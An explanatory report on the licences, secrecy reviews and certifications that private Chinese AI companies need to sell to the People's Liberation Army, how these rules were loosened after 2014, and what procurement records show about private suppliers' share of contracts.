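# Barriers to Private Chinese AI Firms Selling to the People's Liberation Army

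## The credentials private suppliers needed before the reforms of 2014

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese state's policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology and capacity. It invites private companies to do research, manufacturing and maintenance for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which Chinese officials call civilian participation in military work (民参军). *Open Arms*, a study by Angliviel de la Beaumelle, Spevack and Thorne (2019) for the American research group C4ADS, traces the policy's aim from a 1940s slogan of Mao Zedong's about providing for army and people together to 2015, when Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy. According to the study, secrecy, bureaucracy and vested interests stifled earlier attempts, but the policy can now draw on more civilian technology because commercial drones and artificial intelligence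 (AI) fit readily into military hardware.

Before 2014, a private company that wanted to sell to the PLA needed up to four credentials, known in Chinese as the "four military industry permits" (军工四证). A weapons licence permitted it to develop or make items on an official list. A secrecy qualification permitted it to handle state secrets in weapons work. Quality certification confirmed that its management met the military standard, and a contractor qualification made it an approved supplier of equipment. How many of these a firm needed depended on what it was selling and how the PLA was buying it, which is often hard to determine for software.

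### Who buys for the PLA

Equipment purchasing covers weapons and their related systems and parts. The PLA's General Armament Department oversaw it before the military reorganisation that began in 2015. The department was replaced by the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), a civilian agency that replaced an older commission, COSTIND, regulates the defence industry. Staff from the PLA's military representative offices check at factories and research institutes that suppliers honour their contracts and control quality.

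PLA units also buy ordinary goods and services. One example, though from long after 2014, is the *软件开发服务项目需求参数公示* (2025), a notice of requirements for a software development service from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The university wanted a supplier to upgrade its graduate admissions and training system, its cloud platform and a mechanism for exchanging data across networks. The software had to run on Chinese hardware and software, and the university was to receive all source code and intellectual property. Some of the coding standards were available only to the winning bidder, after it had signed a confidentiality agreement. A firm that builds AI tools could plausibly bid for non-weapons work of this kind.

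For equipment purchasing, the official texts are fairly plain about credentials. In its *Implementation Opinions on Encouraging and Channeling Private Capital* (2012), SASTIND told private enterprises that took part in weapons research and production to obtain a weapons licence and a contractor qualification, and a secrecy qualification too if the work was classified. The *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises* (2014), in CSET's translation, add quality certification to the list. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.)

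The requirements for general purchasing have to be inferred from the scope of the equipment rules. The weapons licence applied only to items in the licensing catalogue, and the contractor qualification, by its official title, was for units that make equipment. Secrecy law is broader and applies to any business involving state secrets, regardless of which budget funds the work. A firm selling ordinary software to an unclassified office therefore probably needed none of the four credentials, although these rules did not prevent a cautious buyer from asking for one. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues report that the licensing system made a similar distinction between "military products" and "civilian products for the military".

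### The weapons licence

The weapons licence had the strongest legal basis of the four. It was based on the *Regulations on the Administration of Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Licensing*, dated 6 March 2008, which the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission issued jointly (China Daily, 2009). The regulations appear in the State Council's gazette (2008) as Decree No. 521. COSTIND had run a licensing system under its own measures since 2005, so the decree gave an existing practice higher legal rank.

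Article 3 prohibited anyone without a licence from researching or producing the weapons and equipment in the licensing catalogue, unless the State Council and the Central Military Commission approved an exception. The civilian defence-industry regulator drew up the catalogue with the General Armament Department and the department responsible for military electronics, after consulting other ministries and military bodies. The 2005 catalogue was three times as long as the 2015 version, which had 755 items, according to SHINE's *China relaxes restrictions on weaponry research, production*.

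The *Measures for the Implementation of Weaponry Research and Production Licensing* (2010), an order of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, require a licence for research and production of whole weapons, systems, and dedicated supporting products (专用配套产品). Code written to steer one type of missile fits the last category much more easily than a general translation package does. The measures exempt theoretical and basic weapons research, so a company could study the mathematics of target tracking without a licence and would need one only when that work turned into a product on the list.

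Under the 2010 measures, SASTIND, the national civilian regulator, received and reviewed applications for Class I licences. Provincial defence-industry departments received applications for Class II, the lower class, and forwarded an opinion to SASTIND, which made the decision and issued the licence. The General Armament Department also reviewed applications and sent military representatives to join the site inspections. A private firm applying for a Class II licence therefore had to deal with provincial, national and military authorities before making a sale.

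The evidence on what each licence class covered, and who could hold it, is clearest for the years up to 2009. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues write that in this period Class I, the higher category, covered complete weapons systems, key subcomponents and core supporting products, and that the state reserved it for state-owned firms. Private manufacturers could apply to make non-critical subcomponents and ordinary supporting products. The 2009 end date suggests that the formal reservation lapsed then, but it is unclear whether SASTIND granted Class I licences to private applicants afterwards. SASTIND promised equal treatment in 2012, as discussed below, but that policy statement does not prove that it treated private applicants equally in practice.

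Article 1 of the 2008 licensing regulations gives their purposes as orderly research and production, secrecy, and stable quality. Another article lists principles that include both "rational layout" and the encouragement of competition, which can conflict. A regulator concerned with layout may reject a competent firm because the country already has enough makers of a given part, and in that respect the licence was a tool of industrial planning as well as a check on the applicant.

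The licence covered only the specialism or product it named, and it listed the firm's name, legal representative, registered address and work site. It was valid for five years. SASTIND's *国防科工局行政审批事项公开目录*, its public list of the approvals it administers, quotes the rules on renewal and withdrawal. A holder that wanted to renew had to apply six months before expiry. One that wanted to withdraw had to give six months' written notice and could not stop production until SASTIND had made arrangements with the General Armament Department. For a young software company, which may drop a product line within a year, the withdrawal rule could be as much of a deterrent as the application.

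### The secrecy qualification

The secrecy review was meant to establish whether an organisation could be trusted with state secrets. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2010), the revised State Secrets Law, put the national secrecy administration in charge of secrecy work across the country, with local offices down to county level. Article 34, as SASTIND quotes it, required a secrecy review of enterprises whose business involved state secrets, including weapons research and production and the integration of classified information systems. An AI company could therefore come under review for building software into a classified network, even if it did no weapons work.

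Separate measures set out how officials were to examine and certify organisations that developed or made weapons. SASTIND cited these measures in 2012 when it told private firms applying for classified tasks to obtain the "corresponding" qualification, which implies levels matched to the sensitivity of the work. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, explains that Level 1 applied to the most sensitive items and technologies. Its three examples are a manufacturer of the Dongfeng-4 intercontinental missile, an institute that develops inertial navigation, and one that works on electromagnetic protection. All three belong to state-owned defence groups and hold all four credentials.

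The lower levels are less certain for this period. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that publishes a commercial guide to the credentials, describes a two-level scheme but dates it to July 2021, so it does not show what the rules were in 2013. SASTIND's opinions of 2012 do not specify the levels or how long a qualification lasted.

The substance of the test is easier to reconstruct. SASTIND expected private entrants to strengthen their awareness of secrecy and their systems for protecting classified information, and to accept responsibility for both. The State Secrets Law required organisations that handled secrets to assign responsibility for secrecy internally, take protective measures, train staff and carry out inspections. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2014), in effect from that March, added that they should set up a secrecy office or assign staff to the work, as their needs required,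 and include secrecy in annual appraisals. Suppliers had to pay for these measures even if they won no contract.

Secrecy rules also applied to a firm's staff. SASTIND's list of activities requiring approval includes private trips abroad by core staff with access to secrets, hiring people from outside mainland China into classified posts, and supplying state secrets in dealings with foreign partners. AI research depends heavily on international conferences and on recruiting from foreign laboratories. A company whose researchers worked this way would probably have had to separate its classified work from everything else or accept limits on staff who were used to travelling freely.

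### Quality certification and contractor qualification

To obtain quality certification, a supplier had to show that its way of working was reliable enough for military products, as judged against a national military standard, or GJB (国家军用标准), in the 9001 series. The PLA General Armament Department's *装备质量管理术语* (2006), a terminology standard, drew on both GJB 9001A-2001 and GB/T 19000-2000, a civilian standard for quality management. Military and civilian quality management therefore shared many concepts, and a company with a civilian quality system already had something to build on. The same document added 110 terms to the 85 it kept from its predecessor, partly to cover the research and use of equipment. By the end of the decade, GJB 9001B-2009 was the version in use.

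Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues examined 70 certificates and concluded that each authorised a company to research, test or produce a particular product or type of product. One, issued under the 2009 standard to Shenzhen Xinhua Tiantai, an information technology company, covered data storage systems, computing applications and mobile phone software. This shows that a standard with its roots in manufacturing could accommodate a software business.

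It is less clear exactly who issued the quality certificate before 2014. The 2014 opinions attribute the credential systems jointly to the State Council and "relevant military departments", and TIMEWELL names the military's equipment departments among the authorities for quality certification today. It is also unclear how long the certificate lasted under the old rules and which sales required it. The 2012 opinions do not mention quality certification, while the 2014 opinions treat it as one of four established systems.

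The contractor qualification was the PLA's own approval of a firm as a party to equipment contracts. TIMEWELL describes it as eligibility to deliver directly to the military. The qualification's legal basis was the Provisions on the Administration of the Qualification Examination for PLA Equipment Manufacturing Units. A weapons licence, by contrast, allowed a firm to make a listed product.

Read literally, SASTIND's 2012 opinions required a private firm to apply for the contractor qualification even if it only sold a component to a state-owned defence group and never contracted with the PLA. SASTIND recognised that private enterprises could work either independently or in cooperation with defence-industry units, and told those taking part in weapons tasks to apply, with no exemption for firms that came in through a partner. The opinions did not divide the qualification into classes or say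 how long it was valid. A component supplier might still have managed without it if the interpretation of the later rules also fits the old ones.

### What private firms could already do on paper

Private firms could still supply the military before the 2014 reforms, and Beijing encouraged them to do so. In guiding opinions on the "non-publicly owned sector", COSTIND (2007) argued that private participation would foster competition, strengthen China's capacity for independent innovation and raise the level of weapons development. The opinions applied to the defence industry a 2005 State Council document that supported private business. In July 2007, COSTIND also published its *Guide to the Participation of the Non-Publicly Owned Sector in National Defense* (2007), which CSET describes as detailed instructions on the permits private companies needed.

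In the opinions of 2012, SASTIND went further and promised private investors the same treatment as state-owned defence enterprises in permission to enter, competition for tasks and tax. It opened four fields to them: weapons research and production, investment in defence-industry construction, the restructuring of state defence enterprises, and dual-use technology. Private capital could hold any share in projects that met the requirements of an unclassified investment catalogue. SASTIND and the General Armament Department both had to give an opinion before any restructuring that involved the capacity to make weapons.

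This welcome had limits. SASTIND recommended open tendering for projects that did not directly involve national security or military secrets, needed modest investment, were general in nature, or already had plenty of qualified makers. These were the less sensitive and less distinctive parts of the market. It also planned to announce equipment purchases, but to target the announcements according to a firm's specialism and the classification level of its work. A newcomer with no classified work would presumably have seen the fewest announcements, and so would have had to invest in credentials with little idea of the demand. SASTIND itself wanted the licensing, contractor and secrecy reviews to be quicker and better coordinated, and officials repeated this complaint in 2014.

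Ownership was the hardest limit. SASTIND encouraged only domestic capital, which excluded money from foreign countries, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. That clause defines whom the policy was meant to help, but Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues describe a credential system that banned direct foreign ownership and capped indirect foreign ownership at 20%, counting shares owned by Chinese nationals with foreign spouses. They were writing in 2019, and the 20% figure may not have applied in every earlier year. Still, both texts indicate that foreign capital was a disadvantage. A technology start-up that had taken money from an overseas venture fund could be unable to get a licence, however good its software.

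### One firm and three products

Suppose that in 2013 a private, wholly Chinese-owned AI company has three things to sell to the PLA.

Translation software for an office that handled no secrets, for example, would not have needed a weapons licence, because it was neither a weapon nor a dedicated part of one. Without state secrets, there were no grounds for a secrecy review. If the office bought it as ordinary software, the contractor qualification should not have applied either. The buyer might still have asked for a quality certificate as reassurance.

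The company also offers a system that uses classified data to help commanders make decisions. Secrecy review is unavoidable because Article 34 covers classified information systems as well as weapons work. The PLA's definition of the project would determine whether the firm needed the secrecy qualification for weapons units or another form of approval. The need for the other three credentials also depended on that definition. If the PLA treated the system as command equipment and the catalogue included it, the firm needed a weapons licence and probably the rest of the set. If a headquarters bought the system as an information service, the firm may have needed none of the three.

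The last product, guidance software for an armed drone, is about as clear an example of a dedicated supporting product as software can be. It almost certainly required a weapons licence, though only the catalogue could confirm this and place the product in Class I or Class II. Before 2010, the class would have determined whether a private firm could get the licence, because private firms could not hold one for a key subcomponent.

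| Credential | Translation software, unclassified office | Classified decision-support system | Guidance software, armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons licence | No | **Uncertain**: needed if in the catalogue | Almost certainly; class **uncertain** |
| Secrecy qualification | No | Secrecy review needed; type and level **uncertain** | Yes, if the work is classified; level **uncertain** |
| Quality certification | Probably not; **uncertain** | **Uncertain**: likely if bought as equipment | Very likely |
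| Contractor qualification | Probably not; **uncertain** | **Uncertain**: needed if bought as equipment | Yes for a direct sale; **uncertain** for a subcontractor |

If the same company had a Hong Kong investor with a direct stake of 10%, it could probably still sell the translation software, which requires no credential. It could not sell the drone software if the ownership bar already applied in the form that Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues describe. Whether it could sell the decision-support system would again depend on whether the PLA called it equipment.

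## How the entry rules were loosened from 2014

In 2014, officials acknowledged that the credential system made it too hard for private companies to supply the military. In the *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, which CSET translated, they complained of poorly connected review systems, cumbersome procedures, long approval cycles and high entry thresholds. They hoped strong private firms would break industry monopolies and make equipment purchasing more effective. But they credited the reviews with raising quality and protecting state secrets, so they planned to lower the thresholds while strengthening supervision.

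The opinions gave government and military departments until the end of 2014 to coordinate their reviews, cut duplication, open common places to apply and amend the regulations. By the end of 2015, the departments were to have a joint system for supervising and removing suppliers, and private firms were to be doing significantly more military work, at a higher level. Officials set no figure for the increase in private firms' work, so it is hard to judge whether they met that target.

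They also planned to sort suppliers into categories, so that a firm would face only the reviews relevant to its work. CSET explains that the requirements vary with the contract's classification and sensitivity. Under the PLA's 2017 review rules for early-stage equipment research, *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范*, likewise, only applicants for classified topics needed a secrecy qualification, which had to match the project. A private AI laboratory that met the other conditions could therefore propose unclassified research without first passing a secrecy review.

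### A shorter licensing catalogue

On 8 September 2015, SASTIND and the General Armament Department narrowed the scope of the weapons licence by replacing the 2005 catalogue with a much shorter one of 755 items in 11 categories. Wang Xin, a SASTIND official quoted by SHINE, said restrictions now applied only to arms closely related to strategic security, public security and state secrets. Auxiliary products important to those arms still needed a licence.

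Wei Zhe (2019), in *2018年武器装备科研生产许可目录正式发布，军民深度融合进一步推进*, a research note for the brokerage Huachuang Securities, reports that the 2015 catalogue no longer covered ordinary military vehicles or many general subsystems, such as weather radar and steering controls for surface ships. For specialised materials, SASTIND generally kept only the production licence, so that more firms could join in the research. The catalogue became two-thirds shorter, but this did not necessarily open two-thirds of the market, because some of the reduction came from moving the remaining electronics for aircraft, ships and ground weapons into one category and merging overlapping entries. SASTIND also added some items to keep up with new technology.

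In 2017, China's leaders created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, headed by Xi Jinping. At its second plenary session on 22 September, the commission adopted a five-year plan for the defence industry, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017). It also approved guidelines on opening up the industry, which the State Council published that December.

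To carry out the guidelines, SASTIND then promised to list qualified companies regardless of ownership, simplify its reviews and let private firms make kinds of military hardware and software that were still closed to them (Zhao, 2017, *Private firms to get more military contracts*, China Daily). It also promised to treat private and state-owned firms equally when allocating state funds. SASTIND had made a similar promise of equal treatment in 2012, and Zhao noted that state-owned contractors still dominated weapons work.

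SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department cut the catalogue again on 27 December 2018, issuing a version with 285 items in 7 categories, 62% fewer items than in 2015. Wei, citing the *PLA Daily*, writes that the agencies removed many entries for individual devices and components. They also dropped electronic components and general military electronic equipment, and abolished the categories for specialised materials, specialised electromechanical equipment and the management of major weapons projects. Military AI usually runs on or inside electronic equipment, so this cut probably mattered more to AI firms than the one in 2015.

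The reasons for licensing changed too. In 2015, SASTIND's reasons for keeping an item in the catalogue included protecting state secrets. According to Wei, only strategic security and public security remained in 2018. But a company whose product left the catalogue still had to pass a secrecy review if the work was classified.

Some private industries still need licences. Commercial rocket companies in Beijing can use a template letter from the city's economy and information technology bureau to ask for help with a licence application. The applicant must name the relevant item in the latest catalogue and describe its agreements or contracts with customers. A start-up may therefore need to find a customer before it has permission to make the product.

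### The tax cost of leaving the catalogue

Firms that no longer needed a licence could also lose a tax exemption. Under rules from 2014, a military product was exempt from value-added tax if the seller held a weapons licence, made the product itself and sold it to the military or another eligible buyer, and had the contract on an officially approved list. After the 2018 cut to the licensing catalogue, Wang Yichuan (2019) warned in *科研生产许可目录正式发布，军品市场进一步开放*, a report for Minsheng Securities, that companies whose products had been removed might pay more tax in the short term.

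Wei was less worried, arguing that SASTIND and the finance and tax authorities could still approve an exemption for a product outside the catalogue. But Wei lists a weapons licence among the conditions. A large supplier might hold one for another product, while a start-up whose only product had left the catalogue might not have one.

Wei also estimated that, at the 16% VAT rate of the time, a firm with 500 million yuan in previously exempt sales would pay about 34 million yuan in VAT and lose 29 million yuan in net profit if its prices stayed the same. The estimate assumes that costs other than labour, on which the firm can reclaim VAT, take up half of revenue. A software company could owe more unless it qualified for other tax relief, because it spends much of its money on salaries, which carry no VAT to reclaim.

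### Fewer certificates for suppliers

The military also merged quality certification with the contractor qualification, reportedly in 2017. Under this reform, called "two certificates in one" (两证合一), firms no longer needed separate reviews to get a quality certificate and to become an approved supplier. The quality standard remained, and the Equipment Development Department issued a new version, GJB 9001C-2017, on 18 May 2017. It replaced the 2009 version on 1 July.

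The merger may have saved firms an inspection, but they still had to do most of the preparation. *装备承制单位资格审查咨询服务规范* (2022) is guidance from a Beijing industry association for military-civil fusion, written for consultants who coach applicants. Its checklist for the contractor qualification includes eight groups of quality documents, among them the quality manual, internal audits, inspection records and evidence that the firm controls design changes. It also mentions software quality assurance plans. A young AI company that releases updates every week would probably have to document its work much more formally.

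The Equipment Development Department later tried an easier route for companies that mainly serve civilian markets. Grevatt's *China launches 'deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors*, published by the defence publisher Janes, describes trial rules for registering "military-elected civilian equipment contractors", which appear to be suppliers of civilian products that the military chooses to use as equipment. The Department wanted to ease the administrative burden on private firms and increase competition. A wider rollout was expected if the trial succeeded.

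Grevatt links the trial to China's 2021–25 five-year plan, which suggests the trial began in 2021 or later. It is unclear which reviews a registered firm could skip, how many firms took part or whether the Department extended the scheme. The trial could matter a great deal to an AI company with a finished commercial product, but there is too little evidence to count it as a lasting reduction in the requirements.

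### How a firm applies

A company that wants to sell equipment to the PLA must first check whether its product is in the licensing catalogue and whether the work is classified. Classified work requires a secrecy qualification. The Beijing association describes how to prepare for this in a companion document, *武器装备科研生产单位保密资格认定咨询服务规范* (2022), which follows official rules from 2016. Fourteen other organisations, many of them consultancies, helped draft both documents. They have a commercial interest in applicants needing help, but the steps they describe are specific and refer to official review standards.

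Consultants first check how much of the company foreign investors own, and the nationality, foreign residence rights and foreign marriages of managers and of staff who will do classified work. The person who controls the company must promise to remain in control during the application and while the qualification is valid. This could be awkward for a start-up that expects to raise several rounds of investment.

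The company then sets up a secrecy committee or leading group, decides which posts are classified and trains the people who hold them. It writes rules on 16 subjects, including computers, publicity, foreign contacts and work with subcontractors. It also prepares a secure room and installs approved protective equipment. After a trial run, the company submits its written application. To prepare for the inspectors' visit, staff with classified duties study the secrecy rules and sit a mock examination. The association expects at least 80% of them to get good marks. The inspectors then review the site, and the company corrects any problems they find and reports back.

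A firm whose product is still in the catalogue also needs a weapons licence, for which it applies through the civilian defence-industry authorities. For the contractor qualification, the association's guidance describes the following steps:

1. The firm submits an application form with evidence of its legal status, technical ability, quality management, finances, contract record and secrecy arrangements. The evidence includes audited accounts for the past three years and a declaration that the firm has committed no serious violations in that time.
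2. Reviewers make a preliminary visit, and the firm corrects the problems they identify.
3. The firm submits its application again, with the report of the preliminary review and an account of its corrections.
4. Reviewers make a full inspection, after which the firm may have to make further corrections.
5. The military registers the firm and adds it to the directory of equipment contractors.

A firm without a secrecy qualification can submit a written secrecy undertaking for this review instead. This makes entry easier for suppliers of unclassified equipment, who can apply for the contractor qualification without building the full secrecy system. The requirement for three years of accounts may still be an obstacle for a new company.

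It is unclear how long the process takes or what it usually costs. Much of the expense probably comes before officials see an application, because the firm must first pay for staff time, secure facilities and perhaps consultants, without knowing whether it will win a contract.

### Supervision after approval

After a firm is approved, the PLA's military representatives continue to check it. The Equipment Development Department set out the representatives' duties in GJB 11060-2023, *装备承制单位质量管理体系与资格监督要求*, a standard that took effect on 1 October 2023. It covers the quality system and the contractor qualification together, which fits the earlier merger of the two certificates.

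The representatives draw up an annual plan for supervising suppliers. They make routine checks during contract work, periodic checks, and special checks when something serious happens. They can visit the company or review its documents. They check product quality, changes in the company's ownership, key technical staff, equipment and finances, and whether its secrecy certificate is still valid. They also check how it manages its main suppliers, including whether it pays them.

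When representatives find a problem, they notify the company in writing. The company has to explain the cause and fix the problem by a deadline, and the representatives then check the result. They report major events to higher authorities. These include leaks of secrets, serious accidents and false documents, but also ordinary business events such as a restructuring, a stock market listing or a significant change of premises. They may also report a firm that signs a contract outside the scope of its certificate without the required review. An AI company that often changes its products and investors could therefore attract a lot of attention after it qualifies.

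Some suppliers face civilian inspections under a separate filing system (备案). An annex from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau lists what these firms must show inspectors if their circumstances have changed since they filed. They can present either a secrecy qualification or a secrecy agreement with their customer, and either a military quality certificate or other proof that their quality system is adequate. This is more flexible than requiring a fixed set of certificates, but firms must still provide financial records, customer evaluations and evidence of safe production. It is unclear which products the filing system covers.

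The most recent major change came on 1 March 2025, when revised regulations signed by Xi on how firms carry out military equipment research took effect. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), their 49 articles cover quality control, costs, acceptance of finished work, support measures, safety and confidentiality. They call for open exchange as well as self-reliance, and strengthen supervision and accountability. Nothing in Xinhua's summary suggests that they removed a credential. China also revised its State Secrets Law in 2024, but secrecy reviews for weapons suppliers continued. It is unclear whether SASTIND has replaced the 2018 licensing catalogue.

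### The three products after the reforms

The reforms would have helped the hypothetical AI company from 2013 more with some products than with others. Its translation software probably needed no credentials even before the reforms. If the PLA decided to buy the software as equipment, the registration trial might offer an easier route, provided the trial is still running.

The decision-support system is now less likely to need a weapons licence, because the 2018 catalogue dropped general military electronic equipment. However, a specialised command system could still be listed, and using classified data still requires a secrecy review. The drone guidance software is also less certain to need a licence, since SASTIND removed many entries below the level of complete systems. But missiles remain in the catalogue, and SASTIND moved guidance and control for guided munitions into the missile category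 in 2015, so software that steers a weapon may well still be listed.

| Credential | Translation software, unclassified office | Classified decision-support system | Guidance software, armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons licence | No change: not needed | Less likely than in 2013; **uncertain** | Almost certain in 2013; now **uncertain** |
| Secrecy qualification | No change: not needed | No change: secrecy review needed | No change: needed if the work is classified |
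| Quality certification | No change: probably not needed | Part of the contractor review if bought as equipment | Part of the contractor review |
| Contractor qualification | Probably not needed; lighter registration **uncertain** | Still needed if bought as equipment | Still needed for a direct sale |

In a 2022 call for test instruments, an unnamed PLA unit (中国人民解放军某部) still accepted applications only from companies that already held both a secrecy qualification and a contractor qualification in the relevant field. Applicants also had to be registered in mainland China, have a legal representative with Chinese nationality and be free of foreign control. The unit did not list a weapons licence among its conditions.

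## What contract records show about private AI suppliers

Private companies win many of the PLA's public AI contracts, but state-owned firms receive most of the recorded money. The evidence comes mainly from award notices, in which a buyer names the winner of a contract and often gives the price. CSET researchers have studied these notices twice, for 2020 and for 2023 and 2024.

### Private suppliers in 2020

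The earlier study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), drew on more than 66,000 procurement records from PLA units and state-owned defence groups. It identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, involving 273 suppliers. It classified 166 of the suppliers, or 60.8%, as private companies. Another 24.5% were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises and 8.8% were universities. These are shares of suppliers, so they do not show how the money was divided.

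Most of the private suppliers had fewer than 50 employees, and 108 of the 166 were founded in 2010 or later. None won more than four contracts. Contracts whose notices included a price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million.

Some of these companies may never have sold to the PLA directly. CASC, a state-owned space and defence conglomerate, placed 82 of the 343 orders. A private firm could therefore appear in the records as a military AI supplier even though its customer was another contractor.

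In one direct sale, the PLA Ground Force bought software from 4Paradigm, a large Chinese AI company, to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital was 4Paradigm's largest outside shareholder. They do not give the size of the stake or say whether the money was foreign, but the sale suggests that a link to an international investor did not always keep a company from selling to the PLA.

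The number of listed civilian companies that do military work has also grown. Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai magazine, cites a count by the brokerage AVIC Securities (中航证券) of 25 such companies in 2014 and 143 in 2024. Their share of the defence sector rose from 37% to 59%. The count covers all military work, not just AI, and civilian companies are not necessarily private. The count also leaves out the small, unlisted firms that made up much of CSET's 2020 sample.

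### How CSET chose the notices and classified the winners

The most detailed evidence comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. Most notices announced the result of a competition, and the rest announced purchases from a single supplier.

The researchers first searched for notices containing Chinese terms such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "machine translation". They then sorted the results by checking project titles against longer keyword lists and, separately, by using an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each notice met their definition of AI-related. When the two methods gave different results, a person decided.

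Their broad definition covers AI software, hardware that may support AI, and the collection, processing or labelling of data, but excludes medical systems. The title keywords include "server" and "simulation", so some winners may be ordinary computer suppliers or makers of training equipment.

The language model also extracted the winners, bidders and prices, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. They found 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners. They looked into the ownership of the 338 organisations that had won at least twice, and sorted them into three groups:

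- **State-owned enterprises** are companies that report that the state owns them.
- **Research institutions** are mostly universities and research institutes. Institutes run by state-owned enterprises count as part of those enterprises.
- **Nontraditional vendors** are companies that do not report state ownership.

McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its website. This reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. It also makes the big state groups look more dominant than they would if each institute were counted separately. The electronics conglomerate CETC, for example, ranks first among state-owned enterprises with 90 contracts, but it has dozens of semi-autonomous institutes. One of them, the 54th Research Institute, won seven contracts.

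The label "nontraditional vendor" depends on what a company discloses, and McFaul and colleagues write that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Corporate records show how such ties can arise. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) describes Hunan GEOSUN, a technology company that had won seven of the nine military tenders it bid for since 2020. A former university president founded it, and the university's asset management company owns 1.55%. State money can also reach a firm through several layers of ownership. WireScreen (2026), a business data company, traced 18.1% of the ownership of the AI developer Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, none of which was a direct shareholder.

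These small stakes do not make either company state-owned. But they are a reason to treat the figures for nontraditional vendors as an upper estimate of how much the wholly private firms among the repeat winners won.

### Many contracts, but less money

Of the 338 repeat winners, 243 were nontraditional vendors. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either other group. The table compares the three groups. The numbers of state-owned enterprises and their contracts follow from McFaul and colleagues' other figures.

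| Repeat winners, 2023–24 | Organisations | Contracts | Recorded value | Share of recorded value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The vendors won almost half of the contracts in the table but only about a quarter of the recorded value ($100.8 million out of $387.1 million). State-owned enterprises' contracts were, on average, more than four times as large as the vendors'. Research institutes belonging to state-owned enterprises won $132.9 million from 121 contracts, more than the 243 vendors received from 764.

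Missing prices probably do not explain the gap. About 22% of the vendors' contracts had no recorded value, compared with 21% for state-owned enterprises and 36% for research institutions. If the unpriced contracts in each group were worth as much on average as the priced ones, the vendors' share would still be about 26%. It could be lower if buyers tend to leave out the prices of their largest purchases from state-owned firms.

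The 1,222 companies that won only once are a bigger gap in the evidence, because McFaul and colleagues did not classify them. The full set of notices records $535.5 million in contracts, so about $148 million went to these single winners. Nontraditional vendors' share of all recorded value would be 19% if none of the single winners were nontraditional and 47% if all of them were. The true figure is probably in between, since new and small firms seem more likely to win once than repeatedly.

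The typical vendor won modest sums. The 243 repeat winners averaged about $415,000 each in recorded contracts over two years, before subtracting the cost of qualifying.

But a small public contract can be worth more than its price. McFaul and colleagues point out that doing a public job well may give a company access to contracts that are not openly advertised, which can have higher margins than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies and improve their reputation. These benefits may explain why thousands of organisations bid for such small jobs.

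Most of the vendors are small, and two-thirds started after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, just after officials began loosening the entry rules. The reforms may have encouraged new suppliers, but China's civilian technology industry was also growing quickly in those years. McFaul and colleagues do not claim to know why the firms were founded.

The PLA's total AI-related purchasing also grew, from 1,039 award notices in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which does not match their counts.) The recorded value of these awards rose by 12.5%, to $183.2 million. McFaul and colleagues do not break this growth down by type of supplier, so it is unclear whether private firms' share rose. Comparing the two CSET studies does not resolve this, because the earlier one classified all the suppliers it found and used a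 different test of ownership.

### Why similar success rates do not prove equal access

In the contract data collected by McFaul and colleagues, nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding on, compared with 61% for research institutions and 63% for state-owned enterprises. The researchers argue that these figures cast doubt on the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition, at least for the contracts in their data. They acknowledge that their data on losing bids are incomplete.

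Each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders. If eight companies compete and a private firm comes fifth, the notice omits that firm. A group of firms that often finished fourth or lower would therefore appear to win a larger share of its bids than it did.

The comparison also covers only organisations that won at least twice, so it excludes the more than half of the 3,789 bidders that won nothing. This helps explain why the rates are so high. If every notice named three bidders and one winner, the success rate across all bidders would be about a third. If private firms are more common among the bidders that won nothing than among the repeat winners, their true success rate is lower than 61%.

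Contract records omit firms that never qualified. A start-up that could not get a secrecy qualification, or gave up on the paperwork, would not have bid for work that required it, so even a complete record of bids would show only how companies fared once they were able to bid.

Finally, the groups may have been competing for different work. A vendor that wins 61% of its bids for small simulation projects might not beat CETC for a large command system contract. The success rates are good evidence that some private firms can win repeatedly, but weak evidence that private firms have the same chances as state-owned ones.

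### What the public notices leave out

McFaul and colleagues used only public notices, so their totals almost certainly understate the PLA's AI purchases. The records from 2020 include the titles of classified notices, so they give some idea of what is missing. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues' figures, 12% of the award notices and 52% of the notices setting out buyers' requirements were confidential or secret. A company without clearance would have had trouble even learning the details of much of what the PLA wanted to buy.

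Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. At that rate, the $535.5 million recorded for 2023 and 2024 would be about a sixth of two years' spending. The estimate is rough because they assumed that AI's share of the equipment budget matches its 1.9% share of public contracts, and the number of contracts is a poor guide to spending when their sizes vary so much.

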